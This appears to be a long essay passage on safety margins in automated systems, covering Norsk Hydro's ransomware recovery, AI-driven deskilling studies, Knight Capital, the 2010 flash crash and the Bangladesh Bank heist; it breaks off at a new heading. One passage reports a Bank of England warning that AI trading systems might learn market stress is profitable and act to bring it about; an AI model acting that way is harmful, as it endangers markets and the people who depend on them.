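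The guide only partly supports Byres. The agencies object to relying on an air gap as the only defense, but they treat the gaps in old plants as a useful starting point and call dividing a network into separate zones one of the most effective protections available.

Old equipment often can't perform the checks that zero trust requires. A controller from the 1990s, for example, may have no way to verify a user's identity. CISA considers it unreasonable to apply office methods wholesale. The agencies recommend a guarded computer at the boundary that identifies everyone who connects from outside, which could cover an AI service as well as a human technician. They also insist on emergency access, because locking out an operator during an accident could cause the harm that the login system was meant to prevent.

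Restoring an air gap during an attack is harder than keeping one, because once a plant depends on outside data, suddenly cutting the connection can halt production or even cause an accident. CISA recommends that each zone be able to run its critical functions alone, and that operators work out beforehand which functions can continue in isolation and for how long. For processes that use AI, the 2025 guidance calls for a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. It also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand.

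## Norsk Hydro and the skills that manual operation needs

CISA worries that AI could erode manual skills, but ordinary automation had already eroded them at the Norwegian aluminum company Norsk Hydro. On 19 March 2019, criminals attacked Hydro with ransomware, which scrambles files so that attackers can demand money for the key. Most of the factory machinery still worked. But workers at some plants could not look up what customers had ordered, and some machines had been automatic for so long that no current employee knew how to run them by hand.

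### Weeks on paper

The attackers had got in three months earlier, when an employee opened an infected email attachment from a customer. On the night of the attack, a worker in Hungary noticed the damage after about two hours and followed a set procedure to take the whole network offline, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*. That stopped the ransomware from spreading, but it left 35,000 employees in 40 countries without the company's network. BloombergQuint counts 500 servers and 2,700 PCs disabled, while Jeffries and colleagues give a figure of more than 20,000 systems at 160 sites.

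Hydro refused to pay. Its head of information security, Torstein Gimnes Are, reasoned that the attackers would still have access afterwards, so the company would have to rebuild its systems anyway.

Hydro (2019) announced that morning that it was isolating its plants and switching to manual operation as far as possible. Its power stations, bauxite mines and alumina refineries ran normally. Its Norwegian smelters did too, but with more manual work. Hydro saw no sign of an effect on smelters abroad, although Fouche and Solsvik (2019) reported in *Aluminum producer Hydro hit by cyber attack* that those in Qatar and Brazil were also on manual operation. Several plants in the Rolled Products and Extruded Solutions divisions stopped because they could not connect to their production systems.

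According to Hydro, Rolled Products was back to normal output within three days, but Extruded Solutions was running at only about half capacity. Extruded Solutions pushes heated metal through shaped dies to make parts for cars, buildings and other products. Its Building Systems unit, which serves the construction trade, recovered last.

| Hydro's update of | Three other extrusion units | Building Systems |
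|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 70–80% of normal output | Almost at a standstill |
| 27 March | Approaching normal | 20% |
| 28 March | 80–85% | 40–50% |
| 1 April | 85% | 60% |
| 5 April | 90% | 75% |

If treated as daily averages, these updates suggest that Extruded Solutions had lost roughly six days of production by mid-April. Hydro's reporting and billing systems took longer to recover and were still behind on 12 April, when the company postponed its quarterly results because of the delay.

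Hydro estimated the total cost of the attack at 650 to 750 million Norwegian kroner in its 2019 annual report and later raised this to about 800 million in *Cyber attack*, a summary on its website. *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019) puts the cost at about $71 million, close to the bottom of the earlier range. By the end of 2019, Hydro had booked 216 million kroner in insurance payouts. Hydro reported no safety incidents in its update of 25 March.

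### Why the smelters kept going

Hydro's production equipment had no direct connection to the group's IT platform, so most factories could keep running for a while, according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*. How long they could continue probably depended on how much new information they needed each day. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, so its staff can largely keep using the previous day's settings. Extruded Solutions, by contrast, makes parts to order for more than 30,000 customers. Hydro's finance chief, Eivind Kallevik, said the critical task was to find each order and the recipe for filling it (BusinessLIVE's *Norsk Hydro cyberattack highlights the crucial role of technology in the aluminium* (2019)).

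The plant at Cressona, Pennsylvania, suffered the worst damage. Hydro has more than 50,000 dies, and software normally told workers which one to take from the shelf. Staff called customers, asked them to resend their orders, and printed the orders using old computers from storage. Salespeople in safety gear ran the sheets to the factory floor. Much of what Hydro called manual operation was therefore clerical work. The ransomware had not directly affected the control systems, but people had to supply the information that software usually provided.

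The power stations had a designed safety margin, since Norwegian emergency rules require hydropower systems to be separate from a company's IT platform. At a welded-tube plant in Lichtervelde, Belgium, the margin came from the sales manager, who distrusted the IT system and printed all the orders every Monday to keep in a ring binder. The attack came overnight from Monday to Tuesday, when the printouts were only hours old, and the plant ran almost as usual while colleagues elsewhere searched wastepaper baskets for printed customer data.

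This is unusually good evidence because the same attack hit similar businesses with and without the printout. However, the story comes from Hydro's own staff, and a tube plant may have simpler orders than Cressona. An attack on a Friday would have left the binder four days out of date. For Hydro, the habit was an accidental safety margin, since the company had not asked for it and could have lost it when the manager retired. In Hamburg, by contrast, a printed list of 16,000 spare parts was part of the site's emergency plan (Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack*).

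### People, paper and practice

Retired employees came back to help, but accounts differ on what they did. BloombergQuint describes pensioners printing and sorting orders at Magnor, east of Oslo. Briggs says the returning staff knew the old paper system. Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communication, told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that they offered expertise in running machines that nobody in the workforce had operated by hand. He would not go as far as newspaper headlines saying that pensioners had saved the company. No one has published an estimate of how much output they added.

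Molland also admitted that "a few too many buttons are removed", and Hydro concluded that it made sense to put some manual controls back. Those controls only work as a fallback if someone knows how to use them, which settings to choose and what the customer wants. A plant can keep every switch and still lose its fallback as experienced people retire and paper instructions go out of date. Ukrainian line crews had stayed in practice because their grid failed so often, but staff at a reliable automated plant get few chances to practise. Banks have a similar problem with retiring mainframe programmers, as a later section describes.

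Newer technology also helped Hydro recover. In Denmark, the IT team bought a server and 25 PCs and quickly programmed a new system for four factories. Standard equipment can help attackers, but it also helped Magnor, which had lost the software for its production line and got a copy on a flash drive from a similar Danish plant.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to people. Operators must watch the system and take over when it fails, which typically means handling an unusual fault under time pressure. This takes more skill than running the plant on a normal day, but automation has removed the daily work that used to build that skill. People are also poor at watching for rare events over long periods.

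Bainbridge concluded that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator may be. She also noticed that automated plants of her time depended on operators who had learned by running the process manually, which later generations would not have done. Thirty-six years later, many of the people at Hydro with that experience were pensioners.

She explains why skills should fade, but not how quickly or how much practice would preserve them. Researchers have started to measure this among people who use AI, mostly in medicine and education.

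### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) compares 795 procedures from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unaided procedures from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

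The drop persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the before-and-after comparison was not randomized, and other things had changed. Poland suspended its bowel-screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before. The study had no data on how long they spent examining each bowel, which affects how much they find.

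Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of procedures, less often than they had without it a few months earlier. The difference was not statistically significant, but it may be a sign that the patients or the workload had changed. Budzyń and colleagues conclude instead that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the unaided group had already become worse at finding adenomas.

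A lack of practice also seems an unlikely cause, because the doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI and had almost 28 years of experience on average. If the effect is real, over-reliance on AI is a better explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI may become less focused and motivated without it. Attention may well recover faster than a lost skill would.

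A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a less well-validated measure than adenoma detection.

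| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. But the trial could have missed a moderate decline, and AI had not improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. The Polish study therefore more closely resembles the first day of an outage, while the Norwegian study resembles the weeks that follow.

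### People who never learn the skill

Studies of beginners measure a different problem, since someone who learns with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin tested 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI help were worse at understanding, reading and debugging the code, particularly if they used the AI passively, and were not significantly faster, according to *Brainrot* (2026). In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who asked for AI help did worse after it was withdrawn. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, but how much people reasoned independently predicted their later performance better than how often they asked.

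*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews similar work. One study of 26,811 Chinese students linked AI use to higher homework scores and lower closed-book exam scores, while Karny and colleagues (2024) found neither a loss of skill nor any lasting benefit after AI help. How people use AI seems to matter. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants who received feedback on their own AI use scored close to, but not above, people who had never had AI.

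None of these studies tested pilots or control-room operators. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the field evidence as one contested study, a template from aviation and some small or correlational findings. That seems fair, and the Norwegian result weakens the case that experts lose skills quickly. The case that beginners learn less when AI does the work is stronger, and it matters more to a plant whose experienced operators are about to retire.

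### Scheduling the practice

If skills fade because people stop practicing, managers can schedule practice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls this the most straightforward remedy in principle, and notes that lost skill is easy to detect because people do worse on assessments they used to pass. But assessments reveal the loss only if people take them without the AI, so managers who never switch off a plant's automation will not find out that its operators have lost skill.

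Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or having them practice on a simulator where that was impractical. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so it is better for maintaining general skills than for rehearsing every emergency.

Jeffries and colleagues recommend training operators in manual operation, including exercises in which they lose control of the equipment or can't see its readings. They don't give costs or results for these drills, and Hydro's experience shows only part of what drills can do. The company had rehearsed a cyberattack, and Molland and Are thought this had helped it mobilize quickly. But Molland admitted that nobody had envisaged an attack on this scale, and Hydro learned that it had removed too many manual controls only when the real attack came.

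As a rough calculation, suppose a factory that runs three shifts a day spends four shifts a year practicing manual operation at half speed. It loses two shifts of output, or two-thirds of a day. If an attack would otherwise stop six days of production, as at Extruded Solutions, and practice halves that loss, the drills save three days per attack. They save at least as much output as they lose only if such an attack comes at least once every four and a half years. Many factories would reasonably decide that this is too much output to lose and drill one production line at a time, or wait for a slow week. Where losing control could injure people or cut off heat or power, lost output is a poor measure of the drills' value.

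AI could also make the paperwork harder to maintain. Hydro's staff needed a recipe for each order, and a conventional system can print one. If an AI system continuously adjusts the machine from sensor readings, there may be no fixed recipe to print. The factory could record the settings that worked for each product and keep a simpler set for manual use, accepting slower production or more scrap. A crew could test the simpler settings by running a morning's orders from paper, without the software, and counting the good parts made by the end of the shift.

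## Stock trading at machine speed: Knight Capital and the crash of May 2010

In the late 1960s, Wall Street brokers could not process trades by hand as fast as customers placed them, and for months the exchanges closed every Wednesday so that clerks could catch up on the paperwork. Computers eventually removed that bottleneck, but they also allowed a faulty program at the brokerage firm Knight Capital to trade for 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, which cost the firm more than $460 million.

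### When clerks could not keep up

In the 1960s, two brokers could agree on a price for shares within moments, but the seller's broker then had to deliver a paper certificate, and an agent had to record the new owner. The delays arose in this second stage rather than from taking orders, according to *The Historical Context of Stock Settlement and Blockchain*. Trading on the New York Stock Exchange grew by a third in 1967 and by another 16% in 1968.

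The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, examined the crisis in its *Study of Unsafe and Unsound Practices of Brokers and Dealers* (1971). The value of securities that the exchange's members had failed to deliver on time rose from about $850 million at the end of 1966 to $4.1 billion two years later. A broker who had not received a certificate could not pass it on, so one failed delivery caused others, and even efficient firms fell behind. The work was slow, but the firms were tightly coupled because they had no spare certificates or staff to absorb a delay.

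The exchanges tried to slow trading to a pace the clerks could keep up with. They shortened the trading day in August 1967 and again in January 1968, according to the New York Stock Exchange's *Crisis in the Securities Industry* (1971). In February they gave brokers five business days to complete a trade instead of four. From 12 June until the end of the year they closed one day a week, which the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* identifies as Wednesday.

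It is hard to tell how much this helped. Trading set a record in 1968 despite 12% fewer hours, and failed deliveries peaked at the end of the year, though the oldest ones had fallen by 22% since July. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) says in *The US paper crunch, 1967-1970* (2007) that the shorter days had little effect, and suggests the backlog eased because investors left the market. But failed deliveries fell by 55% during 1969, when trading was only slightly below the record, so better processing probably helped too.

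Pickard & Company was the first firm to fail, in May 1968. The exchange counted 129 members that closed, merged or sold themselves in 1969 and 1970. BIS gives about 160 failures and a similar number of takeovers and closures, while the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* gives a total of 160 firms that disappeared, about half of them through mergers. Both cite the same history by Joel Seligman, so at least one has probably misread it. The lower total is closer to the exchange's count.

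Slow processing was only part of the reason. Many firms had hired staff and bought equipment to handle the rush, then ran out of money when trading and share prices fell. Slowness also helped thieves, because firms that had lost track of their certificates could not tell which ones were missing. The SEC Historical Society cites one estimate that thieves took $100 million to $400 million from investors between 1964 and 1969.

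Time's 1968 article *Wall Street* blamed brokers for mechanizing their back offices too late. The SEC also found that some firms had computerized too hastily and stopped keeping their old records before they knew the new system worked, which left them without a manual fallback when they were most likely to need one. The more lasting remedy was to stop moving paper certificates. The exchange's Central Certificate Service kept them in a vault and changed the owner's name by computer, although technical problems kept it from playing a major part until 1970.

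### The risk of waiting

Settlement is the exchange of money for securities that completes a trade. Until it happens, each side depends on the other to keep its promise. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $50 each for 1,000 shares, and the seller goes bankrupt before delivering them. If the price has risen to $54, the buyer must spend $4,000 more than agreed to get the shares elsewhere. If instead the buyer goes bankrupt and the price has fallen to $46, the seller gets $4,000 less by selling to someone else.

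A longer delay increases this danger in two ways, as the SEC (2023) explained when it adopted a rule requiring most trades to settle in one business day instead of two. More trades are waiting to settle at any moment, and prices have more time to move. In the SEC's simplified model, each day's price change is independent of the last:

Variance of the price change over *t* days = *t* × variance over one day

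The typical size of a price move grows with the square root of the variance, so a two-day move is about 1.4 times as large as a one-day move. Halving the settlement delay also roughly halves the value of unsettled trades, if trading volume stays the same.

The National Securities Clearing Corporation, a clearing house, stands between buyer and seller in most American share trades and takes on the risk that either will default. It offsets each member's purchases against its sales, which reduces what members have to pay by about 98%, and it holds a fund of members' money in case one fails.

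The United States moved to one-day settlement on 28 May 2024, so an investor who sells on Monday now gets the money on Tuesday (SEC, 2024). Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, described the change as a return to a cycle the country had used decades earlier (*Time is Money. Time is Risk*). The *T+1 After Action Report* (2024), by the clearing house's parent company, DTCC, and two industry groups, reports that the clearing house's fund shrank by $3 billion, or 23%, to an average of $9.8 billion. About 2% of trades in the main settlement system failed to settle on time, the same as before.

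These three organizations had led the change, but their figures are specific and plausible. The figures cover only the first two months, though, and are little evidence of how one-day settlement would work in a crash. The SEC acknowledged that firms would have less time to correct errors and that tighter deadlines might introduce "new fragility". DTCC and its partners consider a move to same-day settlement premature.

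Settlement delay is partly an accidental safety margin, because it gives staff time to find incorrectly recorded trades. It doesn't let a firm back out of a trade it regrets, though. In 2012, Knight had three business days to settle its trades, but each was binding as soon as it was made.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in U.S.-listed shares. Part of its business went through a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. Knight accepted the SEC order without admitting or denying its findings.

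In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier step in the software without checking whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading program that the New York Stock Exchange would launch on 1 August. Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete the old Power Peg code at the same time, but a technician copied the update to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On the eighth server, the flag still activated Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should.

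The first warnings were 97 emails that Knight's system sent to staff from 8:01 a.m., about an hour and a half before the market opened. They mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Trading began at 9:30. The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account, but the monitoring software did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure telling its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system, so they searched for the cause while it kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

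By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in 74 others. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and it merged with a rival the year after the error. The SEC's fine was its first under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets (SEC, 2013).

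Spread evenly, the loss was:

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute

At that constant rate, a stop after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved about $409 million. It might well have saved more, because the real rate was not constant. Removing the good code probably made the later minutes worse. Knight also took the final loss on the positions it had built up, not minute by minute, and a smaller position would have been easier to sell without moving prices.

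Knight's old code was the hazard, but trading at human speed would have limited the damage. The system made roughly 1,500 trades a second for 45 minutes. A clerk who misunderstood the instructions and entered a wrong order every ten seconds would have entered 270 in that time, and would probably have questioned why the customer wanted so many shares.

Knight could have replaced that accidental safety margin with several designed ones.

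| Missing safeguard | When it could have acted |
|---|---|
| A second technician checks the update | Before 1 August |
| Staff treat the error emails as alerts | From 8:01 a.m. |
| Software compares outgoing orders with customers' orders | Soon after trading began |
| Software stops trading when a position exceeds its limit | Within about a second, at the average rate |
| Staff have a rule for disconnecting a faulty system | Once they saw the positions |

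The fourth row uses the $2 million limit that Knight had set for the account but not connected to any automatic control. The firm's unwanted positions, counting purchases and sales together, grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. A limit that low might have interrupted legitimate business, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped the program in less than a minute.

Knight had also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test after the market reopened, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Test data had entered a live system, as at NORAD in November 1979. Knight fixed that fault but did not consider whether other programs could also send mistaken orders.

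### The large sale of 6 May 2010

Two years earlier, a program that worked as instructed had contributed to a much larger disturbance. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the U.S. futures regulator, investigated it with the SEC, and they published their main findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

Markets were already falling when an asset manager began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts at 2:32 p.m., worth about $4.1 billion, to protect a larger portfolio against further falls. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

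The selling program targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Its designers had treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. For example, if traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If volume then doubled because fast traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, it would try to sell 3,600, even if there were no new buyers.

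That afternoon, high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the first sales for nine minutes. They then sold aggressively for three minutes. This raised the trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster. For another minute and a half they mostly traded among themselves, because too few longer-term investors were buying.

Those longer-term investors sold about 80,000 contracts and bought only about 50,000 between 2:32 and 2:45, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By 2:45:28, orders to buy SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, had also fallen to about 600,000 shares, a quarter of their level that morning. The E-Mini had lost more than 5% in less than five minutes.

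At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover, and SPY soon followed.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected to the emphasis on the large order. It said the order made up 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was selling. The second figure is weak evidence that the order was harmless, because the program was designed to stay near 9% however much it sold.

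CME Group's better argument is based on what happened after the pause. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It sold the remaining 40,000 or so by 2:51, more than twice as fast as before, while prices were rising. The size of the order alone therefore cannot explain the collapse, and the number of willing buyers mattered at least as much.

### What people and programs do in a pause

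During a pause, traders can usually submit, change or cancel orders, but the exchange does not match them. The pause interrupts a cycle in which each sale triggers the next. Trading programs can compare the price with prices in related markets and submit new orders to buy, so the next sale is less likely to exhaust the available buyers. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, called for "deep breath mechanisms" of this kind in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*.

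A five-second pause is long enough for a program to respond but rarely for a person, who may need several minutes to check a news report, raise money or switch off a faulty system. A committee advising the two regulators thought the pause had worked well on 6 May but might be too short after major news (FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*).

The evidence that the pause helped is fairly strong for a single event, because prices began to recover immediately afterward even though the seller had not stopped. Individual shares provide a rough comparison. No pause applied to them across all exchanges, and some kept collapsing after the E-Mini had started to recover. A few traded for a cent, and the exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades at extreme prices. But share traders had other problems, such as doubts about their price data, so the lack of a pause may not explain all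 of the difference.

The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share when its price moved too quickly, and regulators at first suspected that this had made the crash worse. According to Euromoney's *FX comment*, the slowdowns might have dampened price swings when most trading took place on one exchange. By 2010 many trades took place elsewhere, and an order that could not be filled quickly in New York could go to an exchange with fewer buyers. This was only an early hypothesis, but it shows why a pause needs to cover every place where people can trade the same asset.

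A circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading after a large price move, can speed up the selling it is meant to slow. An investor who needs cash today has a reason to sell before trading halts, and that reason grows stronger as the price nears the limit that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Depositors who fear that their bank will close have a similar reason to hurry, as the next section describes.

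In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main share index fell 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. The index reached both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. On both days, it fell from the first limit to the second within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the rule after its fourth day. Investors were also worried about the economy and the currency, so some of the selling would have happened anyway, but the speed of the fall after trading resumed is hard to explain without the rule.

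American stock markets halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again when it falls 13%. They close for the day only if it falls 20%. The first limit stopped trading four times in March 2020, but prices never reached the second. The wider gap between limits may have helped, because investors who saw the first halt had less reason to expect to be unable to sell soon.

Price limits would not have been enough at Knight. It was trading in 154 stocks, and in 37 of them the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up more than half the volume. A pause triggered by a 10% move might therefore have missed most of the affected stocks. Knight would have caught the problem sooner by noticing that it was buying shares no customer had ordered.

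### AI traders and markets that stay open

The programs of 2010 and 2012 followed fixed rules. An AI system can adjust its strategy, and it might have recognized that high volume at a falling price did not mean there were plenty of buyers. A language model reading Knight's internal emails might also have flagged the 97 error messages about the same program before the market opened. A simple filter could have flagged them too, but only if someone had anticipated the message.

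In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI-based trading could lead firms to hold increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. It also said AI systems might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, discussed market correlations among other AI-related vulnerabilities in an October 2025 report on monitoring. In January 2026, the British parliament's Treasury Committee urged regulators to run AI-specific stress tests.

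These are warnings, not findings that AI has caused a crash. The 2010 crash supports part of the concern, since separate firms stopped buying at about the same time without sharing an AI model. If many firms relied on a few similar models, one misreading of the news could lead them all to sell. Differences between firms' methods are therefore an accidental safety margin. No firm maintains them for the market's benefit, and each may have a good reason to adopt the best-performing model.

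A regulator that tested each firm's system separately might miss this danger. Every system could pass by selling quickly when prices fell, even though the market would fail if they all sold at once. A better test would put copies of several firms' systems in the same simulated market, withdraw some of the buyers, and measure how far prices fell. But firms would be reluctant to reveal their strategies, and the simulation's designers would have to guess how human investors would respond.

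Longer trading hours could remove another margin. Nasdaq, one of the largest American exchanges, announced in March 2025 that it planned to offer trading 24 hours a day, five days a week. Investors in Asia could then trade American shares during their own working day, and anyone could respond to overnight news at once instead of waiting for the market to open.

But brokers also use the hours when the market is closed to check records, correct errors and install software. In 1968 the exchanges closed for more hours because brokers badly needed that time. If trading were almost continuous, a broker would have to install updates while the market was open or disconnect during a quiet hour. A fault at three in the morning might take longer to stop because fewer experienced staff would be at work, and the faulty orders could move prices further because fewer people would be trading. A firm could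 reduce this risk by setting lower automatic position limits overnight and allowing new code to run only when someone with authority to disconnect it is on duty.

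## How fast money can leave a bank: Bangladesh Bank and Silicon Valley Bank

Closed hours give a broker time to correct errors, but they can also help thieves. In February 2016, hackers tried to steal about $951 million from Bangladesh's central bank and got $81 million. Checks on the transfers in New York stopped most of the money, but closed offices there and in Dhaka helped the thieves keep the $81 million. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in a day, and regulators closed the bank before customers could withdraw about $100 billion more.

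### Thirty-five payment orders

Bangladesh Bank keeps dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Staff make payments from it by sending orders through SWIFT, a messaging network that more than 11,000 financial institutions use. A bank that receives an authenticated SWIFT order normally treats it as genuine.

The hackers prepared for more than a year. In January 2015 they emailed employees a link to a supposed résumé, and at least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file, according to an FBI affidavit that the U.S. Department of Justice released in 2018. That May, someone opened accounts in the Philippines under false names. By late January 2016 the hackers had reached the computers that handled SWIFT messages. In a 2016 Reuters investigation, Das and Spicer quote a police forensics chief who said the bank had no firewall and connected those computers with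 second-hand $10 switches.

The fraudulent orders began to reach the New York Fed just before 10 a.m. on Thursday 4 February, when it was late evening in Dhaka. All 35 lacked the name of the next bank in the payment chain, so the Fed rejected them. The hackers fixed the formatting and resent them all, and five went through automatically.

| Orders | Amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $850 million | New York held them back and never paid |
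| 1, to Sri Lanka | $20 million | A bank queried a misspelled name, and the money came back |
| 4, to the Philippines | $81 million | Most of the money disappeared into casinos |

The Philippines has returned about $15 million. On 25 November 2026, a Dhaka court postponed the deadline for the police report on the theft, the hundredth such postponement, according to the news site bdnews24 (2026, in Bengali).

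### A street name and a spelling mistake

The address of the Philippine bank due to receive the money included the word "Jupiter". By chance, an oil tanker and a shipping company on the U.S. sanctions list against Iran had the same name. According to Das and Spicer's sources, the match led the New York Fed to examine the orders more closely. One source called it a "total fluke" that the full amount did not go out.

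The match with "Jupiter" cannot be the whole explanation, because the four orders that New York paid to the Philippines also contained the name. The timing is unclear too. New York's lawyer wrote that staff had set several orders aside for a sanctions check after the five payments went out. But New York's Thursday evening query about 12 of the orders mentioned that the recipients were individuals, and the sources say "Jupiter" caused alarm only on Friday. Carolyn Maloney, a member of Congress, asked what distinguished the five paid orders from the others, and the answer is still unclear from the published accounts.

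Sanctions screening is a designed safety margin, with staff to run it and legal penalties for neglecting it. But it exists to stop payments to forbidden recipients, so it protected Bangladesh Bank's money only by accident, and the thieves might have avoided it by choosing a branch on another street.

The Sri Lankan payment was meant for a charitable foundation, which the hackers spelled "fandation" according to Fortune (2016) and "fundation" according to The Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared* (2016). The accounts also disagree about who noticed the error. Fortune credits Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, while The Star credits both Deutsche Bank and a Sri Lankan bank. The FBI affidavit credits only the recipient's bank. Ada Derana's *Bangladesh Bank honours Sri Lankan bankers for foiling 2016 cyber heist* (2025) reported that Bangladesh Bank held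 a ceremony that year for staff of the recipient's bank, Pan Asia. Quite possibly both banks raised questions. Thieves who used a language model to draft their orders today would be unlikely to misspell the word, so banks have probably lost this safety margin without changing anything themselves.

Faster technology in New York would have prevented more of the loss. Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 orders in the previous eight months, none to an individual. The hackers sent about a month's worth in four hours. Credit card companies already looked for unusual patterns as payments came in, but the New York Fed typically looked the next day. A simple rule that held any order to a new kind of recipient would have stopped the four Philippine payments.

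### Four days to raise the alarm

The thieves acted just before the Bangladeshi weekend, which falls on Friday and Saturday. By the time bank staff in Dhaka discovered the theft, the weekend had begun in New York.

| Event | New York time | Dhaka time |
|---|---|---|
| First order arrives | Thursday, 9:55 a.m. | Thursday, 8:55 p.m. |
| New York queries 12 orders | Thursday, just before 5 p.m. | Friday, just before 4 a.m. |
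| Duty officer in Dhaka arrives and finds no printouts | Thursday, 11:30 p.m. | Friday, 10:30 a.m. |
| Dhaka prints the messages and discovers the fraud | Saturday, 1:30 a.m. | Saturday, 12:30 p.m. |
| Dhaka gets a warning through on SWIFT | Monday, 1 a.m. | Monday, noon |
| New York staff arrive for work | Monday, 7:30 a.m. | Monday, 6:30 p.m. |

Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT system normally printed each message automatically, but the hackers' malware had disabled the printer. Because the printer had failed before, the duty officer mistook this sign of sabotage for an ordinary fault and asked colleagues to fix it. They left it for later because it was Friday, the Muslim holy day. When staff restarted the printer, it printed urgent queries from New York, according to the BBC's *The Lazarus heist*.

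Bangladesh Bank took almost 40 hours to discover the theft, and another 54 passed before anyone at the New York Fed was likely to read its warning. Bangladesh Bank had no emergency contact there. Its staff found an email address, telephone numbers and a fax number on the New York Fed's website, but these were for weekdays only. The New York Fed had also relied on SWIFT to send its queries, although a former employee said clients often took up to three days to answer. Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines.

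The New York Fed later set up a 24-hour hotline for about 250 account holders, a source told Das and Spicer. If Dhaka had been able to call one on Saturday, New York could have started trying to recover the money two days earlier. A hotline shortens the response time without slowing legitimate payments.

### Twenty minutes at Binance

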